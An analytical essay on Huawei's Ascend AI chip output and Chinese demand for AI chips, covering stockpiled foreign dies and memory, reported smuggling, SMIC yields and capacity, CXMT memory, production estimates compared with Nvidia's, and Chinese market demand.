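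Huawei had enough foreign dies and memory to make about a million 910Cs without a Chinese foundry or memory maker, though it used some of the parts in 910Bs. Epoch AI estimates that by the start of 2026 Huawei had enough stockpiled memory left for 280,000 more 910Cs, or 430,000 if it had used smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile in 2025.

The leftover memory is of little use for newer chips. Epoch AI points out that even the smaller, 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT needs four 24-gigabyte stacks that are faster than HBM2E.

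### Smuggling after the ban

The evidence for later smuggling is much weaker. It centres on two companies, CoAsia Electronics, which distributes Samsung's memory in Greater China, and Faraday, a chip-design company. The controls cover memory stacks sold on their own, but a finished chip that contains them can go to China if its computing performance is low enough. The SemiWiki forum thread *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?* describes the alleged method, in which CoAsia sold HBM2E to Faraday, which had a packaging company mount it next to a cheap 16-nanometre logic die and then shipped the result. Patel and colleagues say the chips didn't work. The logic die was apparently there only to make it legal to export the memory, which was what the buyer wanted.

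Nobody has published a count of the stacks. Epoch AI estimates the amount smuggled from the two companies' monthly revenue, but calls the estimate "highly speculative". It treats any revenue above a normal baseline as coming from smuggled memory, converts it to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte, and assumes that 80% went to Huawei. That would be enough for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 of the smaller 950DTs in 2026.

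If either company sold more of its other products in a given month, the method would count the increase as smuggling. If smugglers charged $30 per gigabyte, the estimated volume would halve. The accounts also differ on the type of memory. Epoch AI assumes HBM3 or HBM3E, which would suit the 950DT, whereas the SemiWiki account describes HBM2E, which would not. If HBM2E was still arriving in 2026, it could have gone into more 910Cs but not into any 950DTs.

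The accounts also differ on timing. Patel and colleagues say they alerted people privately in January 2025 and published later. In September 2025 they wrote that revenues had returned to normal and that this route had probably closed, but that there could be others. The stockpile is fairly well documented by comparison and matters far more to the 2025 numbers.

### What the foreign parts mean for the dispute

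The teardowns weaken the claim that Huawei had become a self-sufficient rival by 2025. Much of what looked like Chinese manufacturing progress was Chinese design and system-building with Taiwanese and Korean parts. That was an achievement, but Huawei couldn't repeat it once the parts ran out unless SMIC and Chinese memory makers could replace them. The Trump administration announced H200 sales partly because it worried about Huawei. Bloomberg's report, published two months earlier, had already given evidence that Huawei's output depended on foreign stock.

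Given these findings, CloudMatrix384 was probably running at least partly on TSMC dies and Korean memory when it came within about 10% of the H100's output per chip in the earlier tests. So although the tests are good evidence about Huawei's architecture, network and software, they show little about what Huawei can build from Chinese silicon.

Supporters of the controls can take little comfort from this, because Huawei should not have had the dies at all. US rules were supposed to cut it off from TSMC in 2020, but it still got enough TSMC dies for most or all of two years' production. The memory is embarrassing for a different reason. Most of the stacks seem to have left Samsung legally, during a month's notice that the US government had given. Anyone who argues that the controls held Huawei back in 2024 and 2025 has to explain how, given that these leaks supplied most of the parts.

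Patel and colleagues draw the hawkish conclusion that Washington should enforce the rules better, since Huawei would have made far fewer chips without the TSMC dies. That seems right, but the leaks also had effects that better enforcement can't undo. They gave Huawei chips to sell while the chip controls were pushing Chinese buyers towards Ascend. Chinese engineers then spent two years learning to program chips that Huawei might not otherwise have been able to supply, and they will keep that experience and the improved software after the TSMC dies run out.

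### The Ascend 950

The 950 should be a better test of Chinese manufacturing, but there is less physical evidence about it. Tom's Hardware noted that Huawei did not disclose the foundry or how the memory was made when it presented the chip in September 2025. The usual view that SMIC makes the dies on its N+3 process is based on press reports and analysts' judgement.

Teardowns of phone chips support that view indirectly. TechInsights found N+3 in the Kirin 9030, and SemiAnalysis published a teardown of the same chip in June 2026. SMIC can therefore make working N+3 chips in commercial quantities. However, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) predicts that yields on large AI dies will be too low for N+3 to be economically viable, although China might continue for reasons of national pride.

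A rough calculation suggests that this is too pessimistic about dies of the 950's size. If 70% of phone dies work, as in Epoch AI's LogicFolding example, the same defect density implies that about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies. A 35% yield is expensive, but a company with no better foundry could accept it. DeepSeek was also serving paying customers on 950DTs by December, so if SMIC made those dies, N+3 is at least usable for AI chips.

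The closest thing to a teardown is a set of software tests by Shan and Patel, who ran small programs on a 950PR and timed how long each core took to read from different memory addresses. The cores fell into two groups, which confirms that the chip has two compute dies, but timing tests can't identify who made the dies or the memory. Shan and Patel also report that Huawei grades both the dies and the memory stacks and pairs weaker memory with weaker dies, apparently to waste as little as possible.

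The type of memory in the 950PR is also unsettled. Huawei describes it as HBM, and the chip's monitoring software lists it that way. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to phone memory, partly because a picture said to show the 950PR has the memory modules too far from the compute dies for HBM. If Epoch AI is right, CXMT could have supplied the memory in quantity. But the picture may not be genuine, and Epoch AI also says CXMT could have made a custom design. Opening one chip would probably settle the question.

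Huawei is working on more advanced memory. 王 (2026) reports in *华为定制HBM方案曝光* that the company will present a custom design at an engineering conference on 16 February 2027. The design bonds five wafer layers directly together and has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, the newest standard type. It isn't clear whether the design is related to the memory in Ascend chips, or which company would manufacture it.

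## Production estimates: SMIC wafers, memory and total computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, with less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Huawei doesn't publish production figures, so outsiders infer them from factory capacity, memory supplies and leaks. Their estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four, and some forecasts for 2026 have already proved wrong. The number of chips is quite uncertain, but under every estimate published so far, Huawei produces a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power.

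Output depends on the scarcest of three inputs: working logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging. A 910C needs two logic dies and eight memory stacks, so the number of finished chips is

$N = y \times \min(L/2,\ S/8,\ P)$

where $L$ is the number of working logic dies, $S$ the number of memory stacks, $P$ the number of packages that factories can assemble, and $y$ the share of packages that work. In September 2025, for example, Patel and colleagues expected the memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 910Cs, or 200,000 if 80% of packages work. With no other memory available, another million logic dies would not have added a single chip.

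### How many good dies come from a wafer

Public accounts of SMIC's yields are vague. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process gives substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's equivalents, but gives no percentage. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for phone dies of 137 square millimetres, which is a reasonable starting point for a calculation, although it is not a reported yield.

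A simple model, $Y = e^{-DA}$, relates yield $Y$ to defect density $D$ and die area $A$. A 70% yield at 1.37 square centimetres implies $D = -\ln(0.70)/1.37$, or about 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre. At the same defect density, a die of 4.00 square centimetres, about the die size in the Ascend 950, would have a yield of $e^{-0.26 \times 4.00}$, or 35%. The 910C's dies, at 6.65 square centimetres, would have a yield of $e^{-0.26 \times 6.65}$, or 18%.

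The number of dies that fit on a wafer is roughly $\pi d^2/4A - \pi d/\sqrt{2A}$, where $d$ is the wafer's diameter, 300 millimetres, and $A$ is the area of each die. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge.

| | Ascend 950 die (400 mm²) | Ascend 910C die (665 mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 143 | 80 |
| Yield | 35% | 18% |
| Good dies per wafer | 50 | 14 |
| Chips per wafer, at two dies each | 25 | 7 |
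| Good dies if defects halve | 85 | 34 |

A 910C has over 50% more rated computing power than a 950, but a wafer of 950 dies gives about 2.3 times as much computing power as a wafer of 910C dies. If SMIC's defect density is near the level in the table, Huawei was right to make a weaker chip. Halving the defects would give 70% more 950 dies from the same wafers, with no new machines.

Real yields are probably higher than the model's estimates. Defects tend to cluster, so a few dies have several and more of the others have none. Huawei can also switch off damaged cores and sell the rest of the die. If it could salvage half of the defective 950 dies, the usable share would rise from 35% to 68%, though the salvaged dies would be slower.

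### SMIC's capacity

Patel and colleagues give what they call a conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below: 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports a much more ambitious plan to increase capacity fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. But that implies a starting capacity of only about 20,000, less than half of Patel and colleagues' figure for 2025.

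The starting point determines whether logic dies are scarce. At the yields above, and with 80% of packages working, the 2026 output Epoch AI estimates would need about 11,000 wafers a month if SMIC made every die. That is about a quarter of 45,000 but more than half of 20,000. SMIC also has to make Huawei's phone chips and other companies' AI chips.

Patel and colleagues predicted that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend by the end of 2025. But *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes limited manufacturing capacity as a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than chip design. SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter and raised prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). That percentage includes SMIC's older processes, so it doesn't prove that the advanced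 lines are full.

Memory and wafer supply could each be the main limit on production, but for different chips. The 950DT needs HBM, which is scarce, so extra wafers would do little to raise its output. The 950PR probably uses ordinary memory, which China makes in large quantities, so its output is more likely to be limited by SMIC's wafer production.

SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites JP Morgan's estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from starting the wafer to finishing the chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Chips finished in 2026 therefore began as wafers between about May 2025 and April 2026, and much of the capacity SMIC added in 2026 will affect output only in 2027. Long cycles also slow improvements in yield, because engineers wait longer to see the full result of each change.

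SMIC has made progress on its N+3 process. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a phone chip made on N+3 shows continued gains in density but is still well behind foreign chips in efficiency. But density and efficiency are weak evidence of yield, and SMIC's yield on large N+3 dies is still the most important unknown in estimates of logic chip supply.

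### Chipmaking machines

SMIC relies on immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, because it cannot buy more advanced extreme-ultraviolet machines. The DUV machines print 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure and can reach 7 nanometres with repeated exposures.

The controls have not stopped SMIC from buying DUV machines. Patel and colleagues say that ASML may sell its NXT:1980 model, which can make 7-nanometre chips, even to certain SMIC sites. When the United States tightens its rules, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, so Chinese companies can stockpile in the meantime. Huawei has also been buying chipmaking equipment for its own factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cite reports that these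 factories could together exceed SMIC's output by 2026, but there is no public evidence that they have done so.

China also began producing its own immersion DUV machines in July 2026. James (2026), in *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, gives a target of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong (another foundry) and CXMT. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) notes that only a month earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s.

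A working Chinese immersion machine may still be unable to make Ascend chips, because repeated exposures have to line up to within a few nanometres, thousands of times a day. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) puts the first viable Chinese machine for 7-nanometre work at 2038, and adds that Chinese suppliers have under 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating the process needs. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes the programme as moving towards limited commercial deployment, which is probably fair. The first machines could still help Ascend production indirectly by taking over easier layers and leaving ASML's machines for the hard ones, but they would not let SMIC print smaller transistors than it already can.

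### Chinese memory

HBM is difficult to make because losses multiply across layers. The manufacturer etches tiny vertical holes through each memory die, thins the dies, and bonds eight or more into a stack. Suppose a stack has eight layers and one bad layer ruins it. If each layer had a 96% chance of surviving, 72% of stacks would work. If each had an 85% chance, only 27% would.

Those made-up survival rates give results close to the real yields. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E, its most advanced type, meets specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation. CXMT planned to start limited production before the end of 2026 anyway because Chinese chipmakers could get so little memory elsewhere. HBM bought through unofficial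 channels can cost several times the normal price.

CXMT has progressed more slowly than forecasters expected. In October 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, and would mass-produce it in 2026. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later reported a delay to the second half of the year. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by 25 November.

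This casts doubt on part of Epoch AI's model, which starts from a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will devote 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 a year later, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI treats these as year-end figures and adds a five-month delay between wafer and finished chip. Together, these adjustments cut its 2026 estimate by three quarters. It still expects CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, to supply enough HBM for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, an estimate that now looks high.

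DeepSeek was serving customers on 950DTs by December, so Huawei does have some fast memory. Downing reports that Huawei ships its own HBM but doesn't say where it comes from. It could come from early CXMT production, XMC, smuggling or some combination.

Huawei got around much of the HBM shortage by using a different kind of memory in the 950PR, apparently a version of the low-power memory used in phones. Patel and colleagues had earlier dismissed phone memory as unsuitable for leading language models. CXMT is much better placed to supply this kind of memory. It had 10% of global revenue from conventional memory in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters, and *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that it announced two larger-capacity low-power chips in September.

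Huawei's target of 750,000 950PRs requires 96 million gigabytes of memory, at 128 gigabytes each. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to be enough for 240,000 950DTs, which would need only 23 million gigabytes if Huawei is making the smaller, 96-gigabyte version, as Epoch AI assumes.

### How many chips did Huawei make in 2025?

| Source | Chips in 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000, for all of China | Official statement |
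| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | Production targets |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | Top of the public estimates he cites |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | Double the median, as a test |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Supplies of dies and memory |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Supplies of memory and chip mix |

The first two figures come from McGuire, who also credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. But in SemiAnalysis's September 2025 article, Patel and colleagues expected 805,000 finished chips that year. Their figure of 250,000 to 300,000 was for 910Cs made in 2026 with Chinese HBM alone. McGuire may have used an earlier estimate or mixed up the two years.

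The article is also unclear about whether its figures are for dies or finished chips. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC would produce 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025. These are probably dies, since the article also says that Huawei could have finished only 1.175 million chips with unlimited memory. By that count, the memory shortage reduced Huawei's 2025 output by about 370,000 chips, and Huawei had enough dies for roughly one and a half times as many chips as it finished. The figures McGuire cites imply it had enough for three times as many.

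Patel and colleagues' estimate is nearly identical to Epoch AI's, but the two don't confirm each other because both rely on the same count of 13 million stockpiled memory stacks. If Huawei made fewer 910Cs in 2025 than estimated, it had more of that stockpile left for 2026, so the two-year total would change much less than either year's figure.

Revenue offers a rough independent check. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025. If Huawei sold only 200,000 chips, each brought in an average of $37,500, nearly the price that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's far more powerful B300. At 400,000 chips the average is about $19,000, and at 800,000 about $9,400. The official figure of 200,000 therefore looks too low, but we can't tell from revenue whether 400,000 or 800,000 is closer. Huawei also uses some of its own chips, which might not appear in the revenue figure.

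If Epoch AI is right, the Commerce Department underestimated output by a factor of four, and Huawei alone reached the level McGuire had treated as an aggressive assumption. The official number could be read more charitably as an estimate of what China could make without foreign stock. By that measure even 200,000 was high, because China had hardly any HBM of its own in 2025. But Chinese buyers could use every finished chip, wherever its parts came from, so an official who relied on the number to judge how much computing power China was getting would have been badly misled.

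Critics can fairly say that Washington underestimated Huawei's production, but the correct number would still have left Huawei far behind Nvidia. McGuire calculated that with 800,000 910Cs, Huawei would have produced only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. A 950, at 1,000 trillion, counts as 0.505 of an H100. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The 910C's 781 trillion operations per second, divided by the H100's 989 trillion, gives 0.79.

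| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably ordinary low-power memory | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | | 880,000 |

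Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's share of computing power is 3.8%. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is on average 6.6 times as powerful.

Huawei's chip output rises by nearly 90% from 2025 to 2026. Its total computing power rises by only about half if the 2025 mix of chips was as Patel and colleagues describe, because most of the new chips are 950s. About 43% of the 2026 total depends on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, after which Huawei will have to replace most of that memory just to keep output level.

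Still, output went up, although Patel and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that without smuggling China would make fewer Ascends in 2026. They were roughly right about Chinese HBM, and they had expected foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. But they did not anticipate the 950PR, which accounts for half the units in Epoch AI's estimate. McGuire did better by allowing a wide range, with cases of 1 million and 2 million chips for 2026.

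The estimate of 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report, cited by Epoch AI, of what Huawei expected to ship. But half of the estimate is Huawei's target for the 950PR, and Tom's Hardware reported that full-scale shipments would begin only in the second half of the year. Nobody has published a count of what Huawei delivered.

### How much could the estimate be wrong?

The table changes one of Epoch AI's assumptions at a time.

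| Change | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| Huawei makes half the planned 950PRs | 690,000 | 3.0% |
| Every 950PR performs like the slower Atlas 350 card | 800,000 | 3.5% |
| No 950DTs with Chinese HBM | 760,000 | 3.3% |
| Nvidia ships 5.9 million B300s and no faster chips | 880,000 | 6.6% |
| Memory bandwidth replaces computing speed | 1.15 million | 5.6% |

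None of these changes raises Huawei's share to 7%, and most reduce it. Using a different method, Epoch AI similarly finds that Huawei's share is no more than 6%, even at the extremes of its confidence intervals. All these figures use rated speeds, which probably overstate Huawei's share.

The bandwidth row is the better guide to decode. A 910C has 0.96 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, a 950DT has 1.19 times and a 950PR has 0.48 times. Huawei therefore looks about 50% stronger in bandwidth than in computing speed, which helps a company that mostly serves existing models, although Huawei's share is still very small.

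Epoch AI's best-known estimate is based on a stricter assumption, that Huawei has only Chinese HBM. Huawei could then make 240,000 chips in 2026, with about 0.5% of Nvidia's computing power. By 2028 the figure rises to around 1%, with Huawei at roughly 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia at nearly 100 million. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's share rises from 1.4% to 3.2% of Nvidia's over the same period.

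The 1% figure may overstate the effect of the controls because it leaves out the 950PR, whose memory Epoch AI thinks could come from China. With the 950PR included, Chinese memory supports about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output. This is more than four times the figure for Chinese HBM alone, and a better estimate of what Huawei could produce if it lost all foreign memory.

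Epoch AI also asks what would happen if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost over $40 billion even at a low price of $15 per gigabyte, and it is hard to imagine hiding a trade of that size. Huawei might also run out of logic dies before it used all the memory. If it used Ascend 960s, each containing four dies of the 950's size, it would need about 90,000 wafers a month at the yields above, which is more than the total advanced capacity Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have in 2027.

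### From a memory shortage to a chip-quality problem

Epoch AI breaks the gap in computing power between Nvidia and Huawei's domestic-HBM output into two factors. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which multiply to a gap of nearly 200 times. In 2028, Nvidia has only 11 times as much HBM but 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a gap of about 100 times.

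Huawei's suppliers are closing the memory gap, but closing the other gap depends on better chips, which are difficult to make with SMIC's process. The forecast for that second gap is also less certain, because Nvidia has not settled how much memory its Rubin Ultra chip will have. Reports range from 192 gigabytes to one terabyte. If Nvidia uses more memory per chip than the 256 gigabytes Epoch AI assumes, it can make fewer chips and its lead will be smaller.

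After Epoch AI built its model, Huawei brought forward the Ascend 960DT to early 2027. While HBM is the limit, this may not raise Huawei's total output of computing power, because the 960DT provides less computing power per gigabyte of memory than the 950DT. A 960DT has 288 gigabytes and twice the speed of a 950DT, but the same memory would equip three 96-gigabyte 950DTs, which together have three times the speed of one. The 960DT is still a better chip, and customers may need it for large models. A version with less memory would avoid the loss of computing power per gigabyte.

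In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, 14 to 20 times its 2026 output but only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. The estimate is rough because it assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, whose specifications nobody outside the company knows.

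### Other Chinese chipmakers

Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Baidu, Biren, MetaX and other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI computing production, which would put China's total for 2026 at around 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 4.8% of Nvidia's output.

Including other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon, adds only modestly to Huawei's total. McGuire reports that Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, and that its best chip has 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100 from 2020. All 300,000 would come to about 75,000 H100-equivalents. McGuire also estimates that Google's chips alone had about a third as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, so counting every company in both countries would probably leave China further behind than comparing only Huawei and Nvidia does.

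The other Chinese companies matter more as competitors for Huawei's supplies. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028. But Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* names only T-Head and Cambricon as testing CXMT's HBM3E. Huawei may be testing it too, or may have another source. If CXMT spreads its HBM more evenly, Huawei will make fewer chips than Epoch AI expects, but the shortfall for China as a whole will be smaller.

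### The case for faster growth

Some analysts think China could produce much more than these estimates. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) argues that if foundries such as SMIC doubled their capacity and Huawei combined smaller dies with advanced packaging, Chinese companies could make commercially viable chips in large volumes and at reasonable yields. Huawei's 950 is designed this way. Patel and colleagues, who support the controls, calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM. That is about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 17% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

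The 4% figure is not necessarily a permanent ceiling, because without the memory shortage Huawei's output would be several times larger within a year or two. Beijing also seems to see memory as the main constraint. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks China asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

The next limit is the production of logic chips. If SMIC reaches 100,000 advanced wafers a month, uses half of them for Ascend, and keeps the yields in the example above, Huawei could make about 12 million chips the size of the 950 a year, or 6 million H100-equivalents. Halving the defects would raise the total to about 10 million H100-equivalents, around a tenth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

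Tom's Hardware reports a further goal of half a million advanced wafers a month by 2030. If yields stayed the same and half the wafers still went to Ascend, that would be enough for about 31 million H100-equivalents, a third of Nvidia's expected 2028 output. SMIC would have to grow elevenfold in five years from Patel and colleagues' figure, or twenty-five-fold from the lower one, using machines that it can't freely import and that China has only just begun to make. Even then, Huawei probably couldn't finish all the chips, because Chinese memory production in 2030 would be enough for only 12 to 18 million in Epoch AI's optimistic case.

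## Sales and demand: what the Chinese market shows

Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. It has almost certainly overtaken Nvidia in China, where Nvidia had about two thirds of the market in 2024. Critics who warned that export controls would create a Chinese rival can cite these figures. But Chinese companies still want far more chips than Huawei can deliver. In the one quarter of 2026 when they could get Nvidia's older chips in significant quantities, they bought $2.4 billion worth.

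### Who sells AI chips in China

Analysts count different things when they estimate market share, so their figures are hard to compare from year to year. The investment research firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia had 66% of China's AI chip market in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia reported $17 billion of revenue from China, including Hong Kong, in the financial year that ended in January 2025, but that figure includes gaming chips and other products.

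The research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI cards shipped in China in 2025. Nvidia supplied about 55% of them and Chinese companies about 41%, though these shares don't measure computing power. Huawei shipped a little over 800,000 cards, close to the estimates by Epoch AI and by Patel and colleagues, which were based on memory supplies.

In 2026 Huang said that Nvidia's share in China had "dropped to zero". Nvidia said in its annual report that it was "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-centre market, and its forecasts assumed no data-centre revenue from China. But in December 2025 TrendForce had forecast that Chinese suppliers would get only about half of China's high-end market in 2026, and that the market would grow by more than 60%. The Trump administration announced H200 sales that same month, and TrendForce presumably expected more of those chips to reach China than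 did. Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share would fall to about 8% over the next few years.

Huawei's $12 billion figure is also a forecast, but it is supported by orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, three of China's largest internet companies. Tom's Hardware reports that the release of DeepSeek's V4 in April led Chinese cloud companies to buy chips earlier than planned, and that the Ascend 950PR became their main purchase.

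Huawei's revenue is growing roughly in line with its output. Based on Epoch AI's output estimate for 2026 and Patel and colleagues' for 2025, Huawei earns about $13,600 per H100-equivalent in 2026, up from $13,000 in 2025. So most of the extra revenue comes from selling more computing power rather than charging more for it. The revenue forecast predates Huawei's latest price rises, so actual revenue could be higher.

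Other Chinese suppliers are growing too. IDC ranked Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, second among Chinese suppliers in 2025, with more than 250,000 cards. Baidu's chip unit and Cambricon had a little over 100,000 each. Cambricon told investors in January 2026 to expect 2025 revenue of 6 to 7 billion yuan, or up to about $1 billion. That is five to six times its 2024 revenue, but less than a seventh of what Huawei earned from AI chips. IDC estimates that Huawei made about half of the Chinese cards, while Epoch AI assumes it made 80% of the computing power. Both could be right if the other companies' chips are much weaker than Huawei's.

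### A large share of a small supply

Market share is measured against the chips companies bought, which in a shortage can be far fewer than they wanted. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 chips, Huawei can make 20, other Chinese suppliers can make 5, and no one else is allowed to sell. Huawei then has 80% of the market but meets only 20% of demand. If Nvidia is allowed in and sells 40 chips, Huawei's share drops to 31%, but it still sells all 20 of its chips because demand exceeds the total supply by 35.

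As long as the shortage lasts, keeping Nvidia out makes Huawei's share look much bigger without selling one more Ascend.

A captive market lets Huawei charge more even in years when it can't increase production, which supporters of the controls tend to overlook. 950PR prices rose by about 20% after V4 came out, according to Tom's Hardware, and Huawei later raised the 950DT's price by 60%. If all of Huawei's $12 billion in chip sales included a 20% premium, the premium would be worth $2 billion a year. Some of that would have to go to suppliers, since Huawei blamed the 60% rise on scarce components, but it could spend the rest on its next chip.

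### How much computing power do Chinese companies want?

Capital spending is the usual measure of demand, but during a shortage it can understate it. Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 was 13 billion yuan, down 24% from a year earlier. In November the company told investors that it would spend less that year than planned because AI chips were in short supply.

Statements about unfilled orders are more useful. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in the same month that the company couldn't install servers fast enough to keep up with customers' orders, and that its three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan might be too small. DeepSeek limited how much V4 traffic it would serve until more Ascend 950 systems arrived. Huawei said in September 2026 that it couldn't meet demand, and although sellers have reason to claim this, customers were reporting it as well.

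The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance had provisionally budgeted 160 billion yuan for capital spending in 2026, including 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) for AI processors. This one company's processor budget is about the same as Huawei's total expected AI chip revenue for the year.

Prices also suggest that Nvidia chips are scarce in China. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a Chinese university bought two H200 cards in October at a listed price of 437,350 yuan each. That is about $63,000, more than twice the roughly $27,000 that Nvidia reportedly charged large Chinese customers. By late October, a seller was quoting about three times the previous year's price for a server with eight H200s. These prices probably exaggerate the shortage, because a university buying two cards pays more than a large customer like ByteDance,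 and a quote isn't a sale. Memory also became much more expensive in 2026, which raised server prices everywhere.

Renting AI computing also became more expensive. Alibaba's cloud division raised its prices by 5% to 34% in April 2026, citing demand and higher supply costs. Some of the increases applied to T-Head's chips, so Nvidia's chips were not the only ones in short supply.

Nobody has published a good estimate of the shortfall, but two rough comparisons are possible.

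One way to estimate how much of China's demand its own suppliers meet is to compare their revenue with the value of the market. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, valued China's AI market at $50 billion. If Huawei earns $12 billion in 2026 and, as Epoch AI assumes, accounts for 80% of Chinese production, all Chinese suppliers together would earn around $15 billion, or 30% of Huang's figure. That figure may be too high for 2026, because Huang had an incentive to make the lost market sound large and Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese market to reach $67 billion only by 2030. Even if the market were half that size, Chinese suppliers would meet only about 60% of demand.

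Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips. If all ten had the maximum, the licences covered a million H200s. An H200 has the same rated computing power as an H100, so that would exceed the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026. The licences don't oblige the companies to buy, and some may have asked for more chips than they needed. But they would have had little reason to ask if Ascend were meeting their needs.

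### What happened when Nvidia was allowed to sell

Nvidia has twice had American permission to sell China a weakened or older chip, and both times Beijing limited the sales.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, and could have shipped another $2.5 billion worth if the US government hadn't started requiring a licence that month. In July the government promised to grant the licences. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any hidden way to control it remotely, but Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying it. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, H20 sales were about $50 million, 1% of what they had been in the April quarter. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that large orders had not come through because of geopolitics and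 growing competition in China.

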